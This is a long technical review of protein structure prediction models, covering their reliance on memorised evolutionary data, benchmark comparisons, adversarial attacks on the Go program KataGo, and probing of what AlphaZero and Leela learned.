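Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested ESM-2 and concluded that it relies on stored statistics. They began with a recurring error in structure prediction. Cells make shortened versions of many proteins by leaving out a piece, and the remainder often can't hold its old shape because the missing piece helped to pack it together. The predictors still showed the remainder folded much as it is in the complete protein. A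 program that had learned the physics of folding should have accounted for the missing piece.

The team then looked for the source of the contact predictions. They replaced each amino acid in a sequence with every other kind and recorded how the network's probabilities shifted at all the other positions. If a change at position 2 strongly shifts the prediction at position 7, the network has linked the two. The resulting table of links can be compared with that of a Potts model fitted to an alignment, and the method works for any protein language model without further training.

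ESM-2 could often find a contact between two positions in a protein from only the stretches of sequence around them. One would expect this if the network had stored pairs of short motifs that tend to occur together in evolution, but not if it worked out the fold of the entire chain.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from proteins that don't exist in nature. Rives's team later moved to Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation. Biohub (2026) reports that its newest models designed proteins to bind five targets important in cancer and immunology. Laboratory tests confirmed binding for 36–88% of the compact designs, depending on the target, and for 15–29% of the designs based on antibodies. The binders had little similarity to any sequence in public databases. In one case, the predicted structure differed from the measured one by only 1.2 Å.

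These designs belong to no protein family, so the language model could not have produced them from memorized families. It might still have used memorized motifs, since a new protein can combine familiar motifs in a new order. The design program also included a structure predictor trained on measured complexes, so its success can't be credited to the language model alone.

The shortened proteins are a better test because the two explanations predict different results for them. Other kinds of models also have trouble with such proteins, though. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* lists truncated sequences among the remaining difficulties of the 2024 round, in which many groups used AlphaFold 3. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that ESM-2 relies on stored motifs, and AlphaFold may well have a similar weakness.

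### When larger models stopped helping

If a language model mainly stores evolutionary statistics, making it larger should help only while there are more statistics to store. ESM-2's contact predictions fit this pattern, improving with model size at first and then levelling off. Yoo's slides attribute the plateau to a training set of only about 50 million sequences (sources give slightly different counts).

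*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024) reports a similar limit, based on training hundreds of models. When models that fill in gaps were trained on the standard sequence database repeatedly, they began to overfit, meaning that they did better on the training sequences but worse on new ones. The remedy was to add *metagenomic* sequences, which come from DNA collected in soil, seawater or animal guts without isolating the organisms.

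Biohub's new language model, ESM Cambrian (ESMC), applies the same remedy on a much larger scale. Its training set has about 2.8 billion sequences, 56 times as many as ESM-2's by Yoo's count. About 156 million come from the standard database UniRef, 621 million from the metagenomic collection MGnify, and 2 billion from the Joint Genome Institute.

The largest version has 6 billion weights in 80 layers, and its training took 2.37 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per amino acid, that is enough to process about 6.6 trillion amino acids. For the first million steps, the network trained on pieces of up to 512 amino acids, and metagenomic sequences made up 64% of the data. For the last 500,000 steps, the limit rose to 2,048 and the metagenomic share fell to 37.5%.

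The result was a steady rise in contact accuracy with computing. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the preprint by Candido and colleagues, reports that accuracy follows the logarithm of training computation almost exactly (R² = 0.99) and had not levelled off at 6 billion weights. In symbols,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(training operations),

so each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount, b. This is the kind of curve Sutton's argument relies on, but it is an expensive one to climb. If going from 10²² to 10²³ operations adds five points, the next five points cost ten times as much again. It also can't continue for ever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

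ESM-2's plateau therefore seems to come from a shortage of varied data rather than a limit of the method. But ESMC differs from ESM-2 in design and training as well as data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of data. The evidence that size still helps also depends heavily on a single increase, from about 600 million weights to 6 billion.

Biohub also tested whether better contact prediction carried over to full structures. It trained structure predictors on top of language models that had been trained with different amounts of computing. The predicted structures, both of single proteins and of pairs, improved as the language model did.

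### ESMFold2 and its scores

Biohub released ESMFold2, its new structure predictor, in May 2026. It handles DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and it can use an alignment but doesn't need one. A prediction goes through these stages:

1. ESMC processes the sequence. Its weights stay frozen, as ESM-2's do in SimpleFold.
2. The program combines the outputs of all ESMC's layers, using learned weights, and turns them into a pair table.
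3. A stack of 48 layers refines the pair table. These are Pairmixer layers, the design that keeps triangle multiplication but drops triangle attention. The program runs the table through the stack repeatedly, up to 6 times in training and 10 times in use, according to *Biological Molecules as Language*.
4. A diffusion model turns random noise into atomic coordinates, as in AlphaFold 3.

If the user supplies an alignment, a separate part of the network adds its information to the pair table.

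The main test was FoldBench, where a predicted complex passes if its DockQ score is at least 0.23. In the table, "one sequence" means one sequence for each protein, with no related sequences.

| Test | AlphaFold 3, with alignments | ESMFold2, one sequence | ESMFold2, with alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody with target | 47% ± 2 | 50% ± 2 | 53% |
| Protein with protein | 73% | 70% | 76% |
| Protein with DNA | 82% | 80% | 79% |
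| Single proteins, average LDDT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Published summaries differ by a percentage point or two on some of these figures. For example, Tessl's *esmfold2* gives ranges of 50–55% for antibodies and 70–77% for pairs of proteins.

Biohub's announcement emphasises that ESMFold2 beat AlphaFold 3 on antibodies without using related sequences, but the lead is too small to show that either program is better. ESMFold2 scored 50 ± 2% and AlphaFold 3 scored 47 ± 2%, so the ranges overlap. The benchmark has 172 antibody interfaces, and three points amounts to about five of them. A program with a true success rate of 50% would typically score nearly four points too high or too low by chance, depending on which 172 interfaces were chosen. Testing both programs on the same interfaces removes only some of that uncertainty.

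Extra computing at prediction time makes a much bigger difference. When ESMFold2 generated 1,000 structures for each antibody complex and chose one by its confidence score, its pass rate rose from 49% to 65%. ESMFold2-Fast, a smaller version with 24 layers, also reached 65%. AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions improve with more samples too, so a fair comparison gives both programs the same number of samples.

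ESMFold2 is also somewhat faster. It takes 15.8 seconds to predict the structure of a protein of 1,024 amino acids on an H100, a high-end GPU. According to Neurohive, that is 1.3 times AlphaFold 3's speed. The fast version takes 9.4 seconds. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* claims that predictions from a single sequence are ten times faster, presumably because they skip the search for related proteins. The team used this speed to predict 1.1 billion structures for a new atlas, including 756 million for proteins with no prediction in any earlier database.

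### What outside tests found

*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compared the programs on 162 recent antibody complexes with little similarity to older ones. It grouped similar interfaces into 155 clusters so that common types would not dominate the average. Each program made 25 predictions per complex.

| Program | Success of the most confident prediction | Average success of all 25 |
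|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| ESMFold2 | 48.7% | 39.9% |
| Protenix | 45.9% | 42.1% |
| Protenix with SoupFold | 56.1% | 54.0% |

ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 were again about equal. ESMFold2's typical prediction was slightly worse, but its results improved more from selecting predictions by their confidence scores. Both did much worse than Protenix, ByteDance's open program modelled on AlphaFold 3, when the researchers combined it with their own SoupFold method. The researchers had an interest in SoupFold doing well, but not in how ESMFold2 compared with AlphaFold 3.

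Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports a far larger lead. The company, which sells access to such programs, ran ESMFold2 on FoldBench's antibody complexes and got a pass rate of 71.1%, against a published 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. The 71.1% is higher than Biohub's own figure with 1,000 samples. Tamarind gave the new programs identical inputs and settings but did not rerun AlphaFold 3, so different settings may account for much of the gap. On a harder set of antibody complexes, ESMFold2's lead was smaller, at 65.5% against 60.9%.

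Scores from different tests are hard to compare because the rules for choosing a prediction vary. *BioEmu2* (2026), for example, scores whichever of five predictions is closest to the measured structure. A user could not pick out that prediction for a protein whose structure has not been measured.

### Is the bitter lesson coming for proteins?

Latent Space's *ESM*, an interview with Rives on the day of the release, is titled "The Bitter Lesson is Coming for Proteins". Its introduction says that plain transformers with enough varied data can beat specialised models such as AlphaFold 3 on some of the hardest protein problems. Yoo similarly compares alignments to the hand-made image features that computer vision researchers used before neural networks learned better ones.

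The claim is largely right about ESMC, which is a standard transformer, learns by a method borrowed from text, and improves predictably with more computing power. Its output can replace an alignment, but scores drop by about 3 points on antibodies, 6 points on pairs of proteins and 0.04 in LDDT on single proteins. The earlier ESM-2 and ESMFold fell much further short of alignments on hard cases.

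Only the first stage of ESMFold2 is a plain transformer. The rest uses a pair table, triangle multiplication and a diffusion model for atoms, all of which came from specialised predictors. Some of ESMFold2's training structures are also AlphaFold's predictions. If the bitter lesson applies here, it has so far applied only to the input, not to the network that builds the structure. SimpleFold went further by removing the pair table, but it trailed AlphaFold 2 on hard proteins. Combining ESMC with a plain transformer like SimpleFold's would test more directly how much triangle multiplication still contributes.

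Latent Space also argues that relying on alignments "hurts generalization", and gives antibodies as the example. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* confirms that AlphaFold 2 is less accurate when an alignment contains no matching changes, as with antibodies and their targets. This shows that alignments can fail to help, but not that they hurt. ESMFold2 does slightly better on antibodies with an alignment, and AlphaFold 3, which always uses alignments, does about as well as ESMFold2 does from single sequences.

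An alignment also may not count as built-in knowledge. People designed the search programs and decided that related proteins would be useful, but the content is raw data from much the same databases that ESMC trains on. On that view, ESMC replaces looking up related proteins with storing information about them in its weights, so it isn't surprising that an alignment still adds something, especially for details too rare to be worth storing.

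Sutton's thesis doesn't require the model to understand folding, so it could hold even if Zhang and colleagues are right that the model stores motifs. Their finding matters more for the method's limits. A network that stores motifs should keep improving as laboratories sequence more kinds of organisms, but it would be of little use on a protein made of motifs absent from its training data.

### Predictors in late 2026

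Predicting the fold of a single protein is close to solved. The assessors of the 2024 CASP round found no missed folds in the units they evaluated. The remaining errors were in finer details, such as irregular stretches of chain and changes of shape caused by a neighbouring protein.

AlphaFold 3 no longer has a clear lead on complexes. In February 2026, ByteDance released Protenix-v1, a model with 368 million weights. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports the company's claim that Protenix-v1 is the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 with training data from the same period, a similar model size and the same amount of computing per prediction. Protenix-v2, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE, another open program, followed within a few weeks of each other. OpenDDE did best in Tamarind's tests.

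The 2026 CASP round would be the best test of whether language models can replace alignments. CASP deliberately sought proteins with few known relatives, such as those of viruses and parasites, and made antibodies and other immune complexes a separate category. Mao and Yang report that EnsembleFold, the winning framework from Nankai and Tianjin, placed first in both the overall score for single proteins and immune complexes. It did so by extending the evolutionary information available to its several prediction engines. They give ranks but no scores, so the margin could be small, and a team that combines many engines has an advantage over any single engine. Still, the result gives no sign that strong groups are ready to abandon alignments.

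CASP's organisers are less positive about predictions of RNA and DNA structure. In the 2024 round and a later public contest, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both approaches failed badly on molecules with no similar known structure.

*Calpha* (2026) describes a general-purpose language model adapted to predict protein structures. It averaged a TM-score of 0.808 on 334 protein chains from FoldBench. The largest SimpleFold did better on all three test sets. The original ESMFold, which is four years older than Calpha, did better on two, with no clear difference on the third. Calpha matched an open version of ESM3, the protein language model that came between ESM-2 and ESMC, on two sets and did better on the third.

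Another strength of the specialised predictors is the accuracy estimates they attach to their structures, which CASP finds consistently reliable. ESMFold2's gains from 1,000 samples depend on such estimates. The general coding agents that Zheng tested could also make several attempts at a protein, but they were barely better than chance at choosing the best attempt.

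## Training data and failures on unfamiliar cases

The rules of a game determine who won, so a program can keep playing itself and get a correct result to learn from every time. A program can also predict any number of protein structures, but only laboratory experiments can check them. *SeedFold* lists only 180,540 measured structures in a training set that runs to September 2021.

In self-play, the opponent is also always as strong as the program, so the games get harder as the program improves. Laboratories choose which proteins to study based on factors such as medical interest or whether a protein will form crystals, not on how well a program can already predict their structures.

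### Training on predicted structures

Designers have filled the gap with distillation, training new predictors largely on the output of older ones. Wang and colleagues trained SimpleFold on about 160,000 measured structures, 270,000 predicted by AlphaFold 2, and 1.9 million from a collection that combines AlphaFold's public database with ESMFold's atlas. For the largest model, they increased the 1.9 million to 8.6 million by taking up to ten proteins from each cluster of similar structures instead of one.

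SeedFold's training set is larger still, at 26.5 million structures. ByteDance's researchers took 3.3 million from the AlphaFold database and made another 23 million by running AlphaFold 2's published weights on sequences from the metagenomic collection MGnify. Only about 2 million of the 23 million fell into clusters already in the AlphaFold database, so the new structures also added variety. Half of the examples drawn during training were still measured structures, so on average SeedFold was trained on each measured structure about 150 times as often as on each MGnify prediction.

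ESMFold2 likewise learned from both the Protein Data Bank and the AlphaFold database, according to Biohub's model card.

A self-play game has a true result even if both sides played badly, but a predicted structure may be wrong, and a network trained on it will learn the mistake. The usual safeguard is to filter structures by AlphaFold's own confidence score. Wang and colleagues kept only structures that averaged above 80 or 85 out of 100, depending on the source. This removes many errors, but it also removes the proteins that were difficult for AlphaFold 2, which are probably the ones the new predictor most needs training data for.

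### How AlphaFold 2's design reaches simpler networks

SimpleFold has no triangle updates, but it was trained mostly on the predictions of networks that have them. AlphaFold 2's design helped it learn protein geometry from fewer than 200,000 measured structures. Its predictions provide millions of examples of that geometry, and a plain transformer may be able to learn from them what it could not have learned from the measured structures. *SeedFold* makes this argument explicitly and proposes using data from AlphaFold 2, whose design is more constrained, to make up for the symmetry missing from AlphaFold 3's output stage.

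This doesn't prove that SimpleFold needs AlphaFold 2's built-in structure. The predictions also carry information from the alignments that AlphaFold 2 used, and perhaps predictions from any accurate model would be enough, whatever its design. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained the 700-million-weight SimpleFold on measured structures alone, and then on three successively larger mixtures. Accuracy on the easier test set, CAMEO22, tended to rise with the number of structures. But every structure they added was a prediction by another program, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of using AlphaFold 2's predictions.

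A cleaner experiment would train the same plain transformer three times, on the same measured structures and the same extra protein sequences. Only the source of the extra structures would change:

1. AlphaFold 2, with alignments.
2. A network with triangle updates that uses a language model instead of alignments.
3. A plain transformer that uses the same language model.

The second and third teachers would have to learn only from measured structures. The existing ESMFold could not be the second teacher, because it learned partly from AlphaFold's predictions. If the student did equally well with the second and third sets, the teacher would not need triangle updates. If it did worse with the third, the difference would measure how much of the updates' benefit reaches the student through the data. Comparing the student's results with the first two sets would give a rough idea of what the alignments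 contribute.

### Programs trained to beat KataGo

In Go, unlimited training data still left KataGo with an unexpected weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained an adversary program to beat it, using AlphaZero's method with two main changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary began with random weights, the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more deeply.

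The first adversary exploited the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules for computer play count every stone still on the board, even a hopeless one. The adversary left stones scattered in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too and won on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

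Another adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo, found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate falls only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it.

More search helped KataGo only somewhat. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97% of its games. With 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

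People can also use the trick without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs this way.

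Self-play may explain how such a simple weakness survived training. Both sides in KataGo's training games shared it, and a program that doesn't detect when a ring is in danger is unlikely to attack one. Self-play could produce unlimited games, but they probably contained few threatened rings.

### Three partial defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with threatened rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

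Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions trained with this defence and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo to beat an adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a kind of transformer designed for images, and trained it by self-play. They attacked every version with adversaries trained specifically against it, and all the attacks in this table use rings:

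| Defence | KataGo-style program's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
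| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. It rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against, and a new adversary almost always lost when KataGo searched more deeply. But the new adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, and it still won most games at 512 simulations, a level at which KataGo is already superhuman. The new rings look much like the old ones to a human player.

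KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring points together, learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues used the transformer to test this explanation. It was vulnerable too, although it was a weaker player than KataGo and needed 32,768 simulations per move to reach top human level, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, but they can't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general.

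Built-in rules prevented the passing trick because programmers could state exactly when it is safe to pass. A rule for rings is harder to write. KataGo already had hand-made inputs that mark groups with three or fewer liberties, and its search follows the rules of capture exactly. But it makes its mistake earlier, when the ring's survival depends on a long fight, and programmers never found a reliable way to evaluate such fights with hand-written code.

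Giving a network a rule doesn't guarantee that it will use the rule well, either. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and KataGo has an input that marks these moves. But one of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where this rule blocked it from capturing one back. That adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

### What happens when the binding site is destroyed

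Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, set traps for protein predictors by hand. They used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding site help to hold the negatively charged ATP. Masters and colleagues altered the 11 amino acids nearest to the ATP in three ways:

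- They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP.
- They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so that it fills the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They then ran AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four still put the ATP in its usual place. With the other changes, some programs moved the ATP, but it stayed in or near the old pocket. In several of these predictions, atoms overlapped.

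In physics simulations of the same proteins, ATP stayed in the normal pocket 61% of the time and in the glycine version 42% of the time, but it never stayed in the other two versions. The predictors' answer to the glycine test was therefore less unreasonable than it looks, but their answers to the other two were clearly wrong.

This problem extends beyond CDK2. In a test of AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, more than half of the molecules it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after each kind of damage. Three of the four programs also kept a drug in the damaged pocket of MEK1, in a complex that was not in their training data.

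Changing the small molecule instead of the protein gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which made it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In simulations, two methyl groups reduced the time it spent bound from 91% to 6%. Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first methyl group was added, AlphaFold 3 moved it away gradually as more were added, and Boltz-1 kept it close to its original site even after the last. When they replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out. These programs have learned something about forces between atoms, but patterns from their training data often override this.

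Masters and colleagues blame the inputs. Changing 11 amino acids barely affects the search for related proteins, so the program receives much the same alignment and templates as before. The training data probably contribute too. They consist of measured complexes, which show molecules that bind, and a predictor has to place every molecule somewhere, so training provides few examples of a molecule that doesn't fit. That can't explain the overlapping atoms, though, and the programs could have placed the ATP elsewhere on the protein's surface.

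### Unfamiliar drug molecules

These traps are artificial, but predictors also have trouble with real complexes unlike their training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff of the four programs tested. A *ligand* is a molecule that binds to a protein, and its *pose* is its position and shape in the pocket.

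The benchmark scores each complex by its similarity to the closest one in the training data. The similarity is the overlap between the two pockets multiplied by the overlap between the ligand poses. If the pockets overlap by 80% and the poses by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction succeeds if the ligand is on average within 2 Å of its measured position and the distances between it and the protein are accurate.

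AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 all became less accurate as similarity to their training data fell. They usually found the right pocket and modelled it fairly well, so most of the error was in how the ligand sat inside it. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the programs largely memorise poses. For comparison, the researchers copied the pose from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3 when success was judged only by the 2 Å standard. The copying method had an unfair advantage because the researchers used the measured answer to choose which complex to copy, but the result still shows that a program can do well on familiar cases with little more than memorisation.

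This problem was hard to see in older tests. In PoseBusters, the benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 easily beat the docking program Vina, 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50 to the training data. AlphaFold 3's success there is real, but it is weak evidence of how well the program would handle a new kind of drug.

More data of the same kind didn't seem to help. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more entries from the Protein Data Bank than Boltz-1. The extra entries made more of the test complexes similar to the training data, but Boltz-2 was not noticeably better at any given level of similarity. The programs did better on ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as variants of common natural molecules. This suggests the programs need training examples of similar ligands in many different pockets, and such examples are rare for drugs.

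For single proteins, AlphaFold 2 could make up for the shortage of known structures with evolutionary information from billions of sequences, but there is no comparable evolutionary record of how proteins bind synthetic drugs.

### Would more physics fix it?

Boltz-1x adds physical rules to Boltz-1. The rules steer each prediction away from impossible geometry while the diffusion model is building it, but they don't necessarily identify the right pose among the many possible ones. Across the four original programs, 23.4% of predictions put the ligand too close to the protein and 16% had the wrong handedness. Boltz-1x fixed most of these errors, but its success rate didn't rise, and it remained just as dependent on similarity to the training data.

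When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based docking program the exact measured shape of each protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. But that shape isn't available for a complex that no laboratory has measured. When the program used AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins instead, it did worse on unfamiliar complexes. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* finds that the newer predictors generally beat conventional docking, although they too struggle with new poses.

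Physics could also help choose among predictions, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Pyrite* (2026) used MM-GBSA, an approximate calculation of binding energy, to rank the poses from Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2. The rankings were barely better than chance, as were those based on the programs' own confidence scores. MM-GBSA helped noticeably only with the researchers' own unreleased predictor, which generates more varied poses.

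### Proteins with more than one shape

A predictor can also get a protein's usual shape right but be badly wrong about how often the protein takes other shapes. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) studies this in Boltz-2. Ordinary sampling could take tens of thousands of predictions to produce a very rare shape, so Hasyim's method makes small changes to the random noise behind an existing prediction, favours results that reach rare shapes, and then corrects the counts for that bias.

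Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments. Boltz-2 predicts the correct folded shape but gives the protein a 0.0025% chance of being unfolded, about 18,000 times too low. The training data may well be the cause, since the Protein Data Bank mostly contains folded proteins.

Hasyim also found signs that Boltz-2 had learned physics. The protein p38α has two pockets that can hold a particular compound. Boltz-2 put the compound in one pocket when it was alone and in the other when a second drug occupied the first, as in the measured structures. However, those structures were in the training data. For a drug bound to MEK1, Boltz-2 gave a 7.9% chance to a second pose that neither experiments nor a force calculation supported. Other MEK1 structures often have a similar chemical group in the same spot, so the pose may come from them.

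Some proteins switch between two different folds. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), AlphaFold's successes with these proteins seem to come from memorised structures. It succeeded in only one of seven cases outside its training set. AlphaFold 2 also sometimes predicted a fold that contradicted strong co-evolution signals in its input. AlphaFold-based programs can predict the second folds of the proteins KaiB and Mad2, but SimpleFold failed to do so.

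Memorisation thus occurred both in AlphaFold 2, despite its triangle updates and frames, and in SimpleFold, which uses a plain transformer. It makes sense that built-in geometry didn't prevent it, because the geometry sets constraints that every protein structure must meet, and both folds of a switching protein meet them. To choose between the folds, or predict how often each occurs, a program needs information about their energies, either from built-in physics or from data that show both folds.

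### Isomorphic Labs' undisclosed design

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug design engine that appears to handle unfamiliar complexes much better than AlphaFold 3. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, where similarity is at most 20. In one example, IsoDDE correctly predicted a molecule bound in a pocket that is closed without the molecule, while AlphaFold 3 failed.

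The company also reports that its system made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 on 334 antibody complexes unlike the training data. Biohub claims only that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on the Runs N' Poses benchmark.

Reporting accuracy as a ratio can hide a low success rate. A program twice as accurate as one that succeeds in 20% of cases still fails in 60%. The larger problem is that Isomorphic Labs has published results for what it calls a subset of IsoDDE's capabilities but has not disclosed enough about its network or training data for others to reproduce it. The improvement could come from built-in physics, a better general method, or more varied data. Škrinjar and colleagues point out that drug companies hold many measured complexes that they have never released, and access to such data could by itself make a program better at complexes unlike those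 in the public data.

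## What the trained networks represent, and how far it can be read

Isomorphic Labs has not published its network, but even a published network comes without an explanation of what it has learned. In a hand-written evaluation function, every term has a name and a weight, so anyone with Deep Blue's tables could look up what a rook on an open file was worth. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers, and each outputs 16,384 unlabelled numbers, called *activations*. Researchers have to infer from these activations what replaced the hand-written terms.

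### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar chess concepts in these numbers. They took the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and added 116 concepts of their own, such as pins and forks. They then ran positions from human games through the network and fitted a *linear probe* for each concept. For a concept with a numerical value, the probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

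estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

Here the z's are activations, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. It sets most of the weights to zero, which limits how much chess the probe itself can compute. If the probe's estimates match the concept's true values in new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in a simple form.

The measure of success, r², is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always guessing the average. If the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe estimates 1.5, 2 and 2.5, its squared errors add up to 0.5. Always guessing the average, 2, gives a total squared error of 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

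McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to every layer at many points during a training run of a million steps. They also tested which concepts predicted the network's own score for a position, and tracked its choice of opening moves.

| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the network's score |
| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it too |
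| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings replace a nearly even spread over all moves |
| 64,000 | Probes recover Stockfish 8's total score with r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| 128,000 | The pieces' values are close to the conventional ones |

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He noticed that the version at 16,000 training steps misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His impressions fit the table well.

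Some concepts weren't found, especially ones about pawns. Others, including threats, were easy to recover from early layers but not from later ones, perhaps because the network uses them only in intermediate steps.

In the 12 cases where a probe most overestimated Stockfish 8's evaluation of White's position, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search doesn't, so its network has to account for them.

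A successful probe shows that a concept can be calculated from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A probe for king safety, for instance, may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany it. McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation, not causation. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Probes can also find only the concepts that someone thought to look for.

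### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that people did not already have. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

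v · z(chosen line, step t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, step t) for every step t,

where z stands for the activations. The idea is that v measures something the better line has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

Schut and colleagues first tested whether an earlier version of the network, which rarely chose AlphaZero's moves, could learn each candidate concept from examples, and removed the 97.6% that it could not learn. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for those concepts about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

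Four grandmasters took part in the final test: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports each result without the player's name.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
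| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three players had 12 puzzles in each round and the fourth had 16, so they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles, respectively. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. The test on the earlier network included such a comparison, and the network learned much more from examples of the concept than from random positions.

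In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and after solving none of the first four puzzles on that concept, solved two of the four later ones. On another concept, playing for space while behind in material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new one afterwards.

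Schut and colleagues also ran a causal test. They shifted AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a concept and checked whether its moves changed to match. The shift improved its results on strategic puzzles about that concept, which is better evidence that the network uses the concept than a probe can give. But people had already labelled the concepts in this test, so the evidence that AlphaZero's play depends on the new concepts is less direct.

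### Looking ahead without a search

Leela's network can choose good moves without tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network looks ahead internally, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

Their main tool was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered puzzle into the original and measured how much less likely the network was to choose the right move. A large drop means the network relies on the information stored at that square.

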